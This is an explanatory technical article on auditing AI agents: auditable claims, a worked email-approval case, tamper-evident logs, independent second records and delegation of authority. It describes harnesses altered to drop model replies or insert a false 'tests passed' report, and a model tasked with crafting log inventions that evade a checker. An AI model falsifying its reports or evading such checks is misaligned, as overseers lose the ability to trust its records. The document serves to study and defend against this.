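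An older method gets these cases right. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, represent a log as an assignment of true, false or unknown to each basic statement, such as "Alice approved email 7". An "or" is true if one side is true, and an "and" is false if one side is false, even if the other side is unknown. Their program checks as much of a policy as the log allows and outputs the rest as a *residual policy*. They prove that the residual policy contains only statements the log leaves unknown, and that it will give the same answer as the original policy once more information arrives. If the firm sent 400 emails and 390 of them stayed inside, the residual policy would cover only the ten emails for which an auditor still needs evidence of approval.

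If a log is missing a field, we therefore can't tell from the log whether a rule was followed in cases where the answer depends on that field. For the rule "a human must approve every email", the answer always depends on the missing field, so the original conclusion still holds.

### Turning a written rule into a check

Structural rules can express quite a lot. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for rules about the order, number and arguments of tool calls, which a program can check without any model's judgement. In one example, an agent answers the same question about some code in two runs and gives identical answers. In the first run it searches the code and reads a file, and in the second it answers from memory. The program checks that a search came before the answer, that the agent opened a file, and that every name in the answer appears in something a tool returned.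 The first run passes all three checks and the second fails all three.

For some rules, the verdict also depends on when the log is checked. The rule "Every search must eventually lead to a citation" cannot be broken while the run continues, because the citation might still come, so Elkoussy and Perez wait until the run ends to check such rules. A deadline limits this wait. For example, Garg and colleagues use a policy that requires a hospital to answer a patient's request for records within 30 days. If the hospital has not answered by day 10, the log cannot yet show whether it met the deadline, but a complete log with still no answer on day 31 would show a violation. The policy also requires the hospital to answer as soon as feasible within the 30 days, and a human has to judge what was feasible.

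Someone also has to translate the written rule into a form that a program can run, and these translations are often wrong. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatic translations into temporal logic, the family of languages that includes AgentLTL, are grammatically valid more than 90 percent of the time but preserve the rule's meaning only 44 to 86 percent of the time, depending on how the translator resolves ambiguities. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a rule with a wrong assumption about the recorded facts may never match anything yet raise no error, so a log full of violations would pass. It proposes having a model that hasn't seen the original rule describe the formal one in ordinary language, then comparing that description with the original. *VIGIL* (2026) instead phrases each rule only in terms of actions, argument names and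 values that occurred in the run, which should at least prevent mismatched names.

### From one action to a claim

Firms usually make claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues ask what it would take to check such a claim. They call a claim about an agent *auditable* when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the required records (which must have named writers and be obtainable by an auditor), and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever the logs contain, because it leaves these things unspecified.

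They adapted this from accountancy, where a practitioner must ask, before accepting an engagement, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Their worked case concerns a firm whose agent summarises documents in a client folder and emails them out. They constructed its records for teaching, and ran no agent. The firm's statement becomes a claim about March 2026:

| The claim must name | In the March claim |
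|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant naming its recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant beforehand |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses, 1–31 March |
| Records and their writers | The agent's own log; the authorization server's log of grants; the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through |
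| Decision rule | The three verdicts below |

A claim that a policy was followed is *contradicted* if the records establish that an authentic action within the claim's scope broke the policy. If the violation is the absence of something, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. The claim is *supported* if every action in scope followed the policy and there is evidence that the records captured all actions in scope. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

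The new claim is narrower than the firm's original one. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve a batch of documents once. A firm could get a "supported" verdict on the new claim and keep advertising the original, so a buyer would need to compare the two.

### The March emails

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It allows the agent to email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but does not record any emails, so the auditor cannot decide whether the March claim is true.

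In state B, three records of an email sent on 4 March match. The agent's log lists a grant. The server's log shows that a user, Alvarez, approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment fingerprint. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with a matching fingerprint that it had computed itself. This email met P-7. Establishing the whole claim still requires the same match for every other delivery in March.

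State C concerns an email sent to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows that Alvarez confirmed the email in the chat window but does not identify a grant. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's log contains no grant that covers it. Because that log is complete for the relevant period, the absence of a grant contradicts the March claim.

A logged click on "yes" in the chat window does not establish that a person authorized the action, because the window is part of the agent's own software, which also wrote the log entry. A grant comes from a separate server that has authenticated the person and keeps its own log of what they approved. A draft internet standard, the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, makes this distinction. A working group adopted the draft and has since replaced it with a successor. In the July 2026 version, Kasselman et al. (2026) write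 that mid-task confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant. They recommend that the agent pass the question to the server, which could, for example, send a request to the person's phone. They add that mid-task confirmations may need further design work.

The draft creates no legal duty, and the requirement that a person approve every email comes from P-7, not from the draft. The verdict in state C is therefore only that the firm broke its written policy, which demands more proof than its original statement did. Zhao and colleagues stress that the verdict doesn't rule out that Alvarez intended to send the email. A person may well have approved it in the everyday sense of the original statement.

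In state D, an email's log entry names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other systems' logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The auditor again finds no grant, but the email is undecidable because a grant may have existed and its record may have been lost with the log. The auditor should not report a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate failing. This case differs from state C only in the state of the server's log, so the verdict depends on whether that log is complete. Establishing completeness is a harder problem, which a fifth state illustrates with a signed log that lacks an email the gateway delivered.

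### Two histories with the same records

Zhao and colleagues back these verdicts with proofs. The proofs assume that the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their records but never invent them. They also assume that independent writers, such as the server and the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team cannot alter those records. A *world* is one possible history of the period, together with the records it left. A decision rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

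Write $R(w)$ for the records that the rule reads in world $w$. The central lemma is that

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2),\ \text{ claim true in } w_1,\ \text{ claim false in } w_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{a sound rule returns "undecidable" in both}$$

The records are the same in $w_1$ and $w_2$, so a rule that reads only the records must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

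The lemma applies to the email in state D, assuming that every other March email complied. In one possible history, a person approved a grant and the server logged it before the migration destroyed the log. In another, nobody approved anything. The surviving records are identical, so the auditor cannot tell from them which history took place. By the same lemma, if an email went to a colleague and the rule exempts internal mail, the auditor can decide that it complied even when the approval field is missing, because it complies in both possible histories.

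Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a rule that always returned "undecidable" would be sound. The requirement to name the missing record makes the verdict useful. In state D, the firm learns that it needs to log the linking identifier on every email.

A corollary applies to policies that require a person to approve each action together with its *effect-setting arguments*, the values that determine what the action does, such as an email's recipient and attachment. Under such a policy, no sound rule can return "supported" unless the independent records show that approval for every action. For example, the server's grant might name an email's recipient but not its attachment. The person may have approved the contract that was sent, or may have approved a covering letter that the agent replaced with the contract. The grant would look the same in both cases, and the agent's own account of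 the approval can't settle which happened, because the agent's side is under audit. Zhao and colleagues point out that the minimum audit fields in the draft's successor include the requested action but not its arguments. A firm that logged only those fields could never show that it had kept P-7.

### Why one exception is enough

The March claim covers every email in its scope, so a single proven violation makes it false. To support it, an auditor must rule out every possible violation, including any that nobody recorded. Suppose the agent's log lists 400 emails. If the auditor can match only 399 of them to valid grants, the claim remains undecidable. Matching all 400 isn't enough either if the agent could have sent another without logging it. The auditor also needs records from something like the gateway, which would have recorded the extra email.

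Earlier work on privacy rules found the same asymmetry. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) considers rules that let an organisation use data only for a certain purpose, such as treating a patient. If the log shows something that nobody pursuing that purpose would have done, the auditor knows that the organisation broke the rule. If everything in the log fits the purpose, the lemma applies, because the same actions may fit another purpose just as well. The paper therefore calls proving compliance "practically impossible".

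Some rules require only that something happen at least once, such as a person reviewing the agent's permissions in March. One authentic record of the review is enough to show that this rule was followed, but showing that it was broken requires complete records. The reverse is true of rules that apply to every action.

Testers can look for breaches before deployment. *PROBE* (2026) trains language models to converse with a tool-using agent and draw out breaches of its rules. On policies held back from training, this raised coverage from 35 to 60 percent. A breach found this way shows that the agent doesn't always follow the policy, but it doesn't establish what the agent did in a particular month.

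The rule also has no tolerance for exceptions, so one unapproved email in ten thousand contradicts the March claim as much as ten thousand would. Accountants handle this with methods such as sampling and a threshold for errors that matter, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave aside. A buyer would probably want a count of exceptions along with the verdict.

More seriously, nobody has tested the method. The proofs hold under their assumptions, but it is a strong assumption that the agent's side never invents an action. If a log could list emails that the agent never sent, an auditor who relied on it might contradict a true claim. Zhao and colleagues say that their case measures nothing, and they describe the experiment they would want. Researchers would plant known violations in runs with complete reference records, then delete fields, whole records or the independent log. They would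 count how often auditors reach the right verdict, correctly answer "undecidable" or wrongly report a contradiction, and they would time each check.

### Rules about what a message says

P-7 never depends on the contents of an attachment, but many of the rules that people care about do depend on contents, such as "the agent discloses no identifying information". Even if a complete log included the full text of an email, there would be no fixed procedure for deciding whether "the surgeon who retired from our Leeds office last week" identifies somebody. Nian et al. and Zhao et al. both exclude such semantic rules from their methods.

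To measure how much of a real law this affects, Garg and colleagues examined the 84 clauses of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, that govern the transmission of patient data. They estimated that a program could settle every statement in 17 of the clauses and at least 80 percent of the statements in another 24. The rest depend more on things like whether a hospital believes that a death was suspicious. A human also has to judge whether a message contains a given patient's data, because messages are in ordinary language. One of their example policies avoids this by having the sender tag each message with the data it contains. A program can check the tags but, as Garg and colleagues note, the tags may not match the message.

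An agent may itself write the field used to check whether it followed a rule. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must not set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. Because the agent fills in that field, looking it up would show only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) suggests having a program check the mechanical rules and a language model check the rest. Rhodes tested whether models can sort rules this way. Four models labelled 832 conditions as either checkable by a fixed procedure or in need of judgement. The conditions came from sources that included the EU's AI Act, American financial guidance and the rules of a deployed credit agent. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases and poorly on regulatory text. On the credit agent's rules,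 they tended to make the same mistake, calling conditions mechanical when they needed judgement. GPT-4o mislabelled 71 percent of the agent's judgement conditions this way, compared with 1 percent of those in the regulatory text. The agent's rules contained only 24 such conditions, so the percentages are rough, and the four models were old by the time of publication. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse, at 92 percent.

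Rhodes then tried a stricter filter, which accepts a condition only if somebody can write a check for it that reads fields the agent cannot write to, responds when those fields change, and gives the same answer when the record is reworded. Of the credit agent's 73 conditions, 20 passed this filter, and 17 of those were mechanical. Simple agreement among the four models had yielded 41 conditions, of which 34 were mechanical. The stricter filter was therefore slightly more accurate (85% against 83%) but found half as many mechanical conditions.

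The remaining option is to let a model judge the content. Nagarajan and colleagues tried this on 300 stored runs, using a rule that forbids an agent to send a person's private information to anyone else. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a run that broke the rule as more suspicious than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On rules that forbid a single action, such as making a purchase, a small model scored about 0.88 whether it read full runs or summaries. On the privacy rule, the same model scored 0.72 with full runs and 0.55 with summaries. When it read summaries, it gave 36 of the 43 violations the lowest possible suspicion score. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that finding no violation does not prove that the agent complied.

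A larger model scored 0.59 on the full runs, worse than the small one, partly because it found little wrong with cases such as patient charts emailed to a clinic's administrative address. Whether that breaks the rule depends partly on what the rule means, which adding fields to the log wouldn't settle. Nagarajan and colleagues got their reference answers by having two much stronger models label every full run, and wrote instructions for resolving disagreements, for instance on which kinds of information count as private. The two models agreed on 290 of the 300 runs, which suggests that a strong model with the complete text and a carefully defined rule could settle most cases. But both models came from the same developer and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right.

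## Does a tamper-evident log prove that the record is true and complete?

No, a tamper-evident log uses cryptography only to reveal changes to an entry after the harness has written it. It can't show that the entry was true when written, or that the harness recorded every action. To check either, an investigator needs an account of the same events from a party that didn't write the log.

### How the protections work

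The simplest protection is an append-only log. Dai and colleagues built one in an ordinary database by giving the logging program permission to add rows but not to alter or delete them. This restricts the program, but not the database's owner, who can lift the restriction.

A *hash chain* makes changes visible instead of forbidding them. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same one. Each entry $e_i$ stores the fingerprint of the entry before it:

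$$\mathrm{prev}(e_i) = H(e_{i-1})$$

Suppose a log has six entries and an employee edits the third. The entry's fingerprint changes, so it no longer matches the copy stored in the fourth. Deleting or moving the third entry also breaks the match. But an employee who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint as well, producing a valid chain with a different history. Removing the last two entries also leaves a valid chain.

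A *digital signature* shows who vouched for the entries. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Outsiders cannot forge or alter entries, but the holder of the private key can still change them and sign the new version. The signature therefore does not protect the log from the firm under investigation if that firm holds the key.

That takes an *outside checkpoint*. The firm periodically gives its latest fingerprint to a party it doesn't control. Each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it, so if the firm later rewrites an old entry, the chain will no longer lead to the fingerprint the other party holds.

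With a chain alone, checking one entry against a checkpoint means recomputing every link in between. A *Merkle tree* shortens this check. The logging program pairs up the entries' fingerprints, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. To show that an entry belongs under a root, the firm supplies only the neighbouring fingerprints on the path upwards, which number seven in a batch of 100 entries.

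Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these methods. Their recorder chains entries together, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and links the batches:

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

Here $M_t$ is the Merkle root of batch $t$, the bars mean joining two values end to end, and $R_t$ is the value the recorder publishes. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value won't match the one recomputed from the remaining batches. The recorder posts each $R_t$ to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. The firm keeps the contents of the entries, encrypted under separate keys, so it can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

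In tests on synthetic agent workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different versions of the log to different people, with no false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Posting the checkpoints for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, cost $2.30, or about a fifth of a cent per checkpoint.

A blockchain isn't always necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues think hash chains on write-once storage are enough for a firm's internal audits. For two firms that have agreed on an intermediary, a timestamping service or a third party's public log may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is meant for disputes between parties who never agreed on whom to trust.

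Even a good checkpoint doesn't cover entries written after it, so an intruder who takes over the machine may still be able to rewrite those. It also doesn't preserve the log itself. If the firm loses or withholds the entries, the other party can't recover them from the checkpoint.

These protections also cannot reveal changes made before they were applied. If a firm starts signing its logs in June and signs everything since January at once, the signatures can reveal a change made in July, but not an edit that an employee made to a March entry in April. Nian and colleagues therefore say that late signing covers only the period after the signature. On their four-level scale of integrity, the firm's log would have risen to the top level in June, even though its March entries were no more reliable than before.

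### Logs that were wrong from the start

Dai and colleagues tested what happens when the harness itself writes a false log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and then modified aider. In 14 runs, the modified aider left a reply from the model out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, reporting that the agent had re-run the tests and that they all passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should, because its fingerprints cover whatever the harness wrote.

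Designers of tamper-evident logs generally know that these logs don't prove a record is true or complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder cannot guarantee the truth of entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine, and they explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Misunderstanding is more likely when a firm tells a customer that its logs are "tamper-proof" and the customer takes this to mean that they are accurate.

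A log can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran it unmodified 28 times with GPT-5.5. Of the 412 tool calls the model sent, 37 were missing from the saved logs, across 19 of the 28 runs. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls alongside others, 14 contained an argument that the harness rejects, and two are unexplained.

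A refused call changes no files, so these gaps may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the agent did to the code. But they matter a great deal when a reader needs to know what the agent tried to do, as the investigator of the firm's email does in looking for the blocked first attempt. Nothing in a SWE-agent log shows that a call is missing. Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they had kept a separate record of the traffic between harness and model. They found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

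### The fourth email

In evidence state E of the March email case, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four such emails delivered from the agent's account.

Zhao and colleagues give three possible explanations. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint for the log, so the firm could also have rewritten the whole chain. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but the March claim covers only emails the *agent* sent. The verdict on this email is therefore "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent it.

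As long as people and agents share an account, a firm can get a better verdict by leaving entries out of the agent's log. In state C, the auditor could prove a violation partly because the agent's own log recorded that it sent the email. Without that entry, the same email would have been undecidable, like the fourth one here. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record the sending program, which would remove most of this advantage.

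They also prove that better seals would not help. Take a history $w$ in which the March claim is true. Let $w'$ be the same history with one more email, which nobody approved and the agent's side did not log. Write $A$ for the agent's log, $\sigma(A)$ for all the signatures, chains and checkpoints computed from it, and $I$ for the independent records. If no independent party recorded the extra email, then

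$$A(w') = A(w), \qquad \sigma(A(w')) = \sigma(A(w)), \qquad I(w') = I(w)$$

The claim is true in $w$ and false in $w'$, so by the same-records lemma a sound rule must return "undecidable". If an extra email of this kind is always possible, no sound rule can classify the claim as supported. Zhao and colleagues call this result the coverage corollary for the records alone. A second corollary adds the middle equation to extend the result to sealed logs, because a seal computed from the entries doesn't change when an action has no entry.

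The proof fails once the gateway records the extra email, because $I(w')$ then differs from $I(w)$. This removes one obstacle to a "supported" verdict, but the auditor still needs a reason to believe that no email could bypass the gateway.

Accountants have long tested separately whether the transactions in a firm's books happened and whether the books include every transaction. To find missing transactions, they start from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. An agent's log can't be checked this way unless someone builds an outside source to compare it with.

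Numbering the entries can help reveal missing ones. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose placing recorders outside the agents at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel, so if event 4 disappears, an auditor sees a jump from 3 to 5. In state E, numbering would help show whether the log had dropped an entry, but it would not reveal an email that the agent sent by a route without a recorder.

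Sardianos and colleagues therefore propose that the firm publish, before the system starts, a sealed list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not record. A court could then distinguish evidence that the firm never planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. The list's usefulness would depend on how honestly and thoroughly the firm compiled it.

### What deployed frameworks keep

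Dai and colleagues checked sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the program that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen kept no append-only log. The other three did, but the framework itself wrote the log. One of these added a checksum, which the framework also computed.

A language model read each framework's source code and cited a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor repeated the exercise and also found no such record, and its verdicts matched the first model's on fifteen of sixteen. Human annotators agreed with 26 of the 33 model verdicts they checked, but all 33 were on other properties. The finding is still fairly solid, because a second independent writer would be hard to miss in a codebase. But it covers only frameworks with public source code, most of them for coding, and four had seen almost no development in the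 past year. It is weak evidence about what a bank has built around its own agents.

### Can a careful reader tell?

Dai and colleagues also tested whether an auditor without a second record could spot a false log by reading it closely. They chose fourteen coding tasks, eight based on real production failures and six from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. Five harnesses using Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, producing 140 primary runs. The researchers repeated all 140 with a DeepSeek model and ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5 for another 84.

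Three models then read the logs of the primary runs and diagnosed the fault in the code, quoting the passages they relied on. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. In a separate test, the researchers altered one copy of each of 115 logs by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding a false one. They kept the changes subtle enough that a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both. Each reader saw one copy at a time and had to judge whether it had been altered. Twenty human annotators did the same, three to a copy, and the table gives their majority verdicts. Five other people read one log per task to name the fault.

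| Reader | Named the fault | Quotes it called corroborated | Quotes that were corroborated | Altered logs it flagged | Unaltered logs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human annotators | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

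The models were good at naming the fault. With the final code alone, they named it in at most 17 percent of runs, so the other material clearly helped. Some of the improvement came from the two outside items, since Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 64 percent of runs with only those items and no log.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. A quote counted as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is generous because it includes tool output that the harness filed. Even so, every model overestimated the share of its evidence that met the standard, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who asks a model for a verdict and supporting evidence may get a correct verdict with a misleading account of how well supported it is.

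Gemini flagged the largest share of altered logs, but it also flagged two in five unaltered ones. The gap between these two rates is about 43 points for both Gemini and Claude, so which is better depends on how common tampering is. Suppose ten logs in a thousand have been altered. Gemini would flag eight or nine of those and more than 400 unaltered ones. Claude would flag about five altered logs and 51 unaltered ones, so even its flags would be wrong roughly nine times in ten.

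Missing entries were especially hard to detect. The researchers showed two of the models the logs from the modified aider and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude rejected all 14 logs with the invented paragraph, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

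All three models are now behind the best available, and a stronger model would probably detect more inconsistencies. But it still could not tell from the log alone that a harness had left out a reply if the remaining entries fit together, because the log would be identical to a complete and accurate log of a shorter run.

### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues then tried recording from outside the harness. A harness must send requests to the model and act on files and programs, so they placed a second log writer at both points. One part logs each request to the model and each reply. The other logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Both write to an append-only, hash-chained ledger, and a public timestamping service provides outside checkpoints.

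Afterwards, a program compares the ledger with the harness's log. It flags ledger text missing from the log as an omission, and text that appears only in the log as an invention or a rewrite. The program checks for exact matches, without using a model. Each log format needs a short set of rules for splitting it into pieces, and some need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error notice.

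On 115 unseen logs from the DeepSeek runs, the program found 109 alterations. It wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals when it used only the types of exemption listed in advance, but only one with exemptions added after the researchers had seen the logs. Because a method usually looks good when its designers adjust it after seeing the answers, the researchers fixed all the rules before producing the GPT-5.5 runs. On those runs, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or rewritten text in any of the 84 unaltered logs. It reported omissions in 15 of the unaltered logs, all of them calls that SWE-agent had really failed to record.

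The researchers later added the other two harnesses under the same rules, and the program found 52 of 56 alterations, again without wrongly flagging an unaltered log as containing false text. When they compared unaltered logs with the ledger from a different task, the program flagged all 199, which shows that the rules were not too lax to catch a mismatch.

A harness could also give the model and the log the same false information. The researchers built one that reported failed tests to the model as passed, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic also contained the false result. That copy alone would not have been enough to reveal the problem, but the ledger also included the operating system's record that the test process had ended in failure. This record exposed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

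The program doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes, because no independent party witnesses them. If the harness never returns a tool's output to the model, the ledger shows whether the process succeeded but not what it printed. The researchers also gave a model the full rules and asked it to add inventions that the program would miss. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, and all 35 exploited the same weakness. A corrected rule, finalized before the second round, stopped all 50 attempts in that round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

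The overhead was low. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, although the researchers' version took 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and it kept each version. Passing model calls through the logging program added about a millisecond. The harder requirement is controlling the agent's surroundings. During the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the outside world only through the logging program, and none of the 84 runs made an outside connection any other way. That is manageable for a seven-minute coding task in a sandbox, but an office agent with a browser, a mailbox and links to a dozen outside services has many more connections to monitor.

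### Who could keep the second record?

Firms already run some systems that could serve, but each sees only part of what an agent does.

| Second writer | What its record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | That an email left, to whom, and the fingerprint of its attachment | Whether anyone approved it, and who sent it if several users share an account |
| Authorization server | Who approved which grant, and when | Whether the agent used the grant |
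| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what the model replied | Whether the harness carried out the tool call |

Zhao and colleagues suggest naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. The comparison also checks the second writer, which may lose entries too. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research on audit logs mostly concerns how to make them immutable, and instead examines whether the ledger stays complete and fast under real load. If the agent's log lists an email that the gateway's log lacks, the gateway may have been overloaded.

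The model provider's copies are a useful check on the log because the firm cannot edit them. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched their ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, though all of those matched too. They collected the 708 copies within a day, but an investigation may start months later, when the provider may no longer have them. A provider is also less independent if it built the harness, as OpenAI did with Codex. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines has no outside provider.

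Collusion is harder to deal with than missing data. In the March case, the gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent. When the firm's internal auditors are checking the agent's team, they may reasonably assume that the team can't alter the other two systems' records. That assumption is less reasonable when a regulator is investigating the firm, because a senior manager could have authority over all three systems. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that there is no way to defeat a colluding recorder within one organisation's systems. The most a design can do is make the recorder's account conflict with one that another organisation holds.

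For email, such an account often already exists. The recipient's mail server has its own copy, and an auditor could ask a sample of recipients to confirm what they received. Outside checkpoints are also more useful here than for the agent's log alone. If the gateway's log receives a checkpoint every hour, the firm can't remove a delivery after a complaint arrives, because its staff would have had to falsify the log within the hour, before they knew which email would cause trouble.

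*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes giving each audit three grades for independence, based on who the parties are, which model the auditor runs on and where the evidence comes from, and publishing the grades with the verdict. It calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". A self-reported log can't clear the firm that wrote it, but that description goes a little too far, because the log can be good evidence against the firm. The agent's entry in state C helped to prove a violation, and a firm has little reason to invent an entry that incriminates it.

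A second writer also cannot record actions that never reach it. The gateway's log is complete only if the agent has no other way to send a message, such as a web form or a personal webmail account. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway check for a valid grant before delivering an email. This would prevent some violations as well as record them, but only in emails that pass through the gateway. An auditor therefore has to examine the network settings and the agent's permissions as well as the two logs.

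Each extra record is also another store of sensitive data. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields needed to apply the decision rule, with limits on who can see them and for how long. In the March case, the gateway keeps a fingerprint of each attachment instead of the attachment itself. The fingerprint is enough to match a delivery to a grant. But if the agent's own log disappears and nobody has kept the file, the gateway's record can show that a document left the firm but not what was in it.

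## What must a record contain to show on whose authority an agent acted?

An independent record can confirm that an agent called an outside service, but not on whose behalf. To establish that, an investigator needs records that identify every party that passed the task along and state what each allowed the next to do.

Suppose Osei, who works in sales, asks agent A whether a customer can afford a larger order. A passes the credit check to agent B. B picks a skill written by a third party, and the skill calls an outside credit service, which returns the customer's full financial history. The customer complains, and an investigator wants to know who permitted the skill's request.

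### Why the log stops at the last executor

The credit service logs B's credential because that is the one that arrived with the request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that a service checking permissions "often sees only the credential holder". The cloud permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft show the service which agent is calling, but not what a human delegated to that agent.

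The firm's own logs may not link a tool call to the task that led to it. Agent A's harness may record that A handed over a task, and agent B's harness may record that B called a tool, but unless the two entries share an identifier, the investigator has to guess whether they belong together.

Credentials can also identify the wrong party. If the skill reuses B's access token, the service will log B as the caller even though the skill made the call. The IETF's draft on agent authorization advises against forwarding tokens like this, mainly because thieves could use them. It also advises against static API keys, which don't convey an identity. A service can also mistake an agent for the person it represents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials.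 The portal treats the agent as if it had a physician's full capabilities and gives it a video assessment that it cannot process. A log of that session might well name the physician and omit the agent.

### From a permission to a signed grant

South and colleagues propose a signed credential that identifies the agent and the user and lists the delegated permissions, with any limits on the context in which they apply. The credential is meant to let outside parties verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for what it is doing.

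The IETF draft calls its framework the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. It builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people connect a calendar app to an account without giving the app their password. In the July 2026 version, a user's permission becomes a grant in four steps:

1. A sends Osei's browser to the authorization server.
2. Osei signs in there and approves the requested access. (A "yes" in A's own chat window would not be enough.)
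3. The server returns a code to A.
4. A exchanges the code for an access token, proving its own identity with its own credentials.

The token identifies A in one field and Osei in another, and states what A may do. Grants can be specific. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's protocol for payments by agents, in which the user's signed authorization contains a fingerprint of the transaction's contents. A grant for a credit check could name the customer in the same way.

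Even a good grant of authority may not directly identify a person, because it traces back to an account. South and colleagues would accept an email account as the user's digital identity, so an investigator may still have to establish who was using the account.

### Narrowing the grant at each hand-over

If A gave B its token, B could do everything that A can, and the service would treat B as A. In OAuth's token exchange procedure, the server instead issues a new token whose nested fields list who is acting for whom. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that these fields record the chain, but no part of the system computes a smaller permission at each hand-over.

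Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, an architecture for enforcing rules on agents as they run, defines what that smaller permission should be. If $p_0$ is the original principal and $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ are the agents that received the task in turn, the authority at step $k$ is what all of them hold in common:

$$\mathrm{auth}_k = \bigcap_{i=0}^{k} \mathrm{authority}(p_i)$$

Suppose Osei may query outside services, read customer records and send emails. Agent A may do all of this and edit calendars. Agent B may query outside services, read customer records and issue refunds. When A hands Osei's task to B, B may only query outside services and read customer records. It may not issue refunds, because Osei lacks that permission, or send emails, because B itself does. Another hand-over can remove permissions but never add them, and the workflow stops if none remain.

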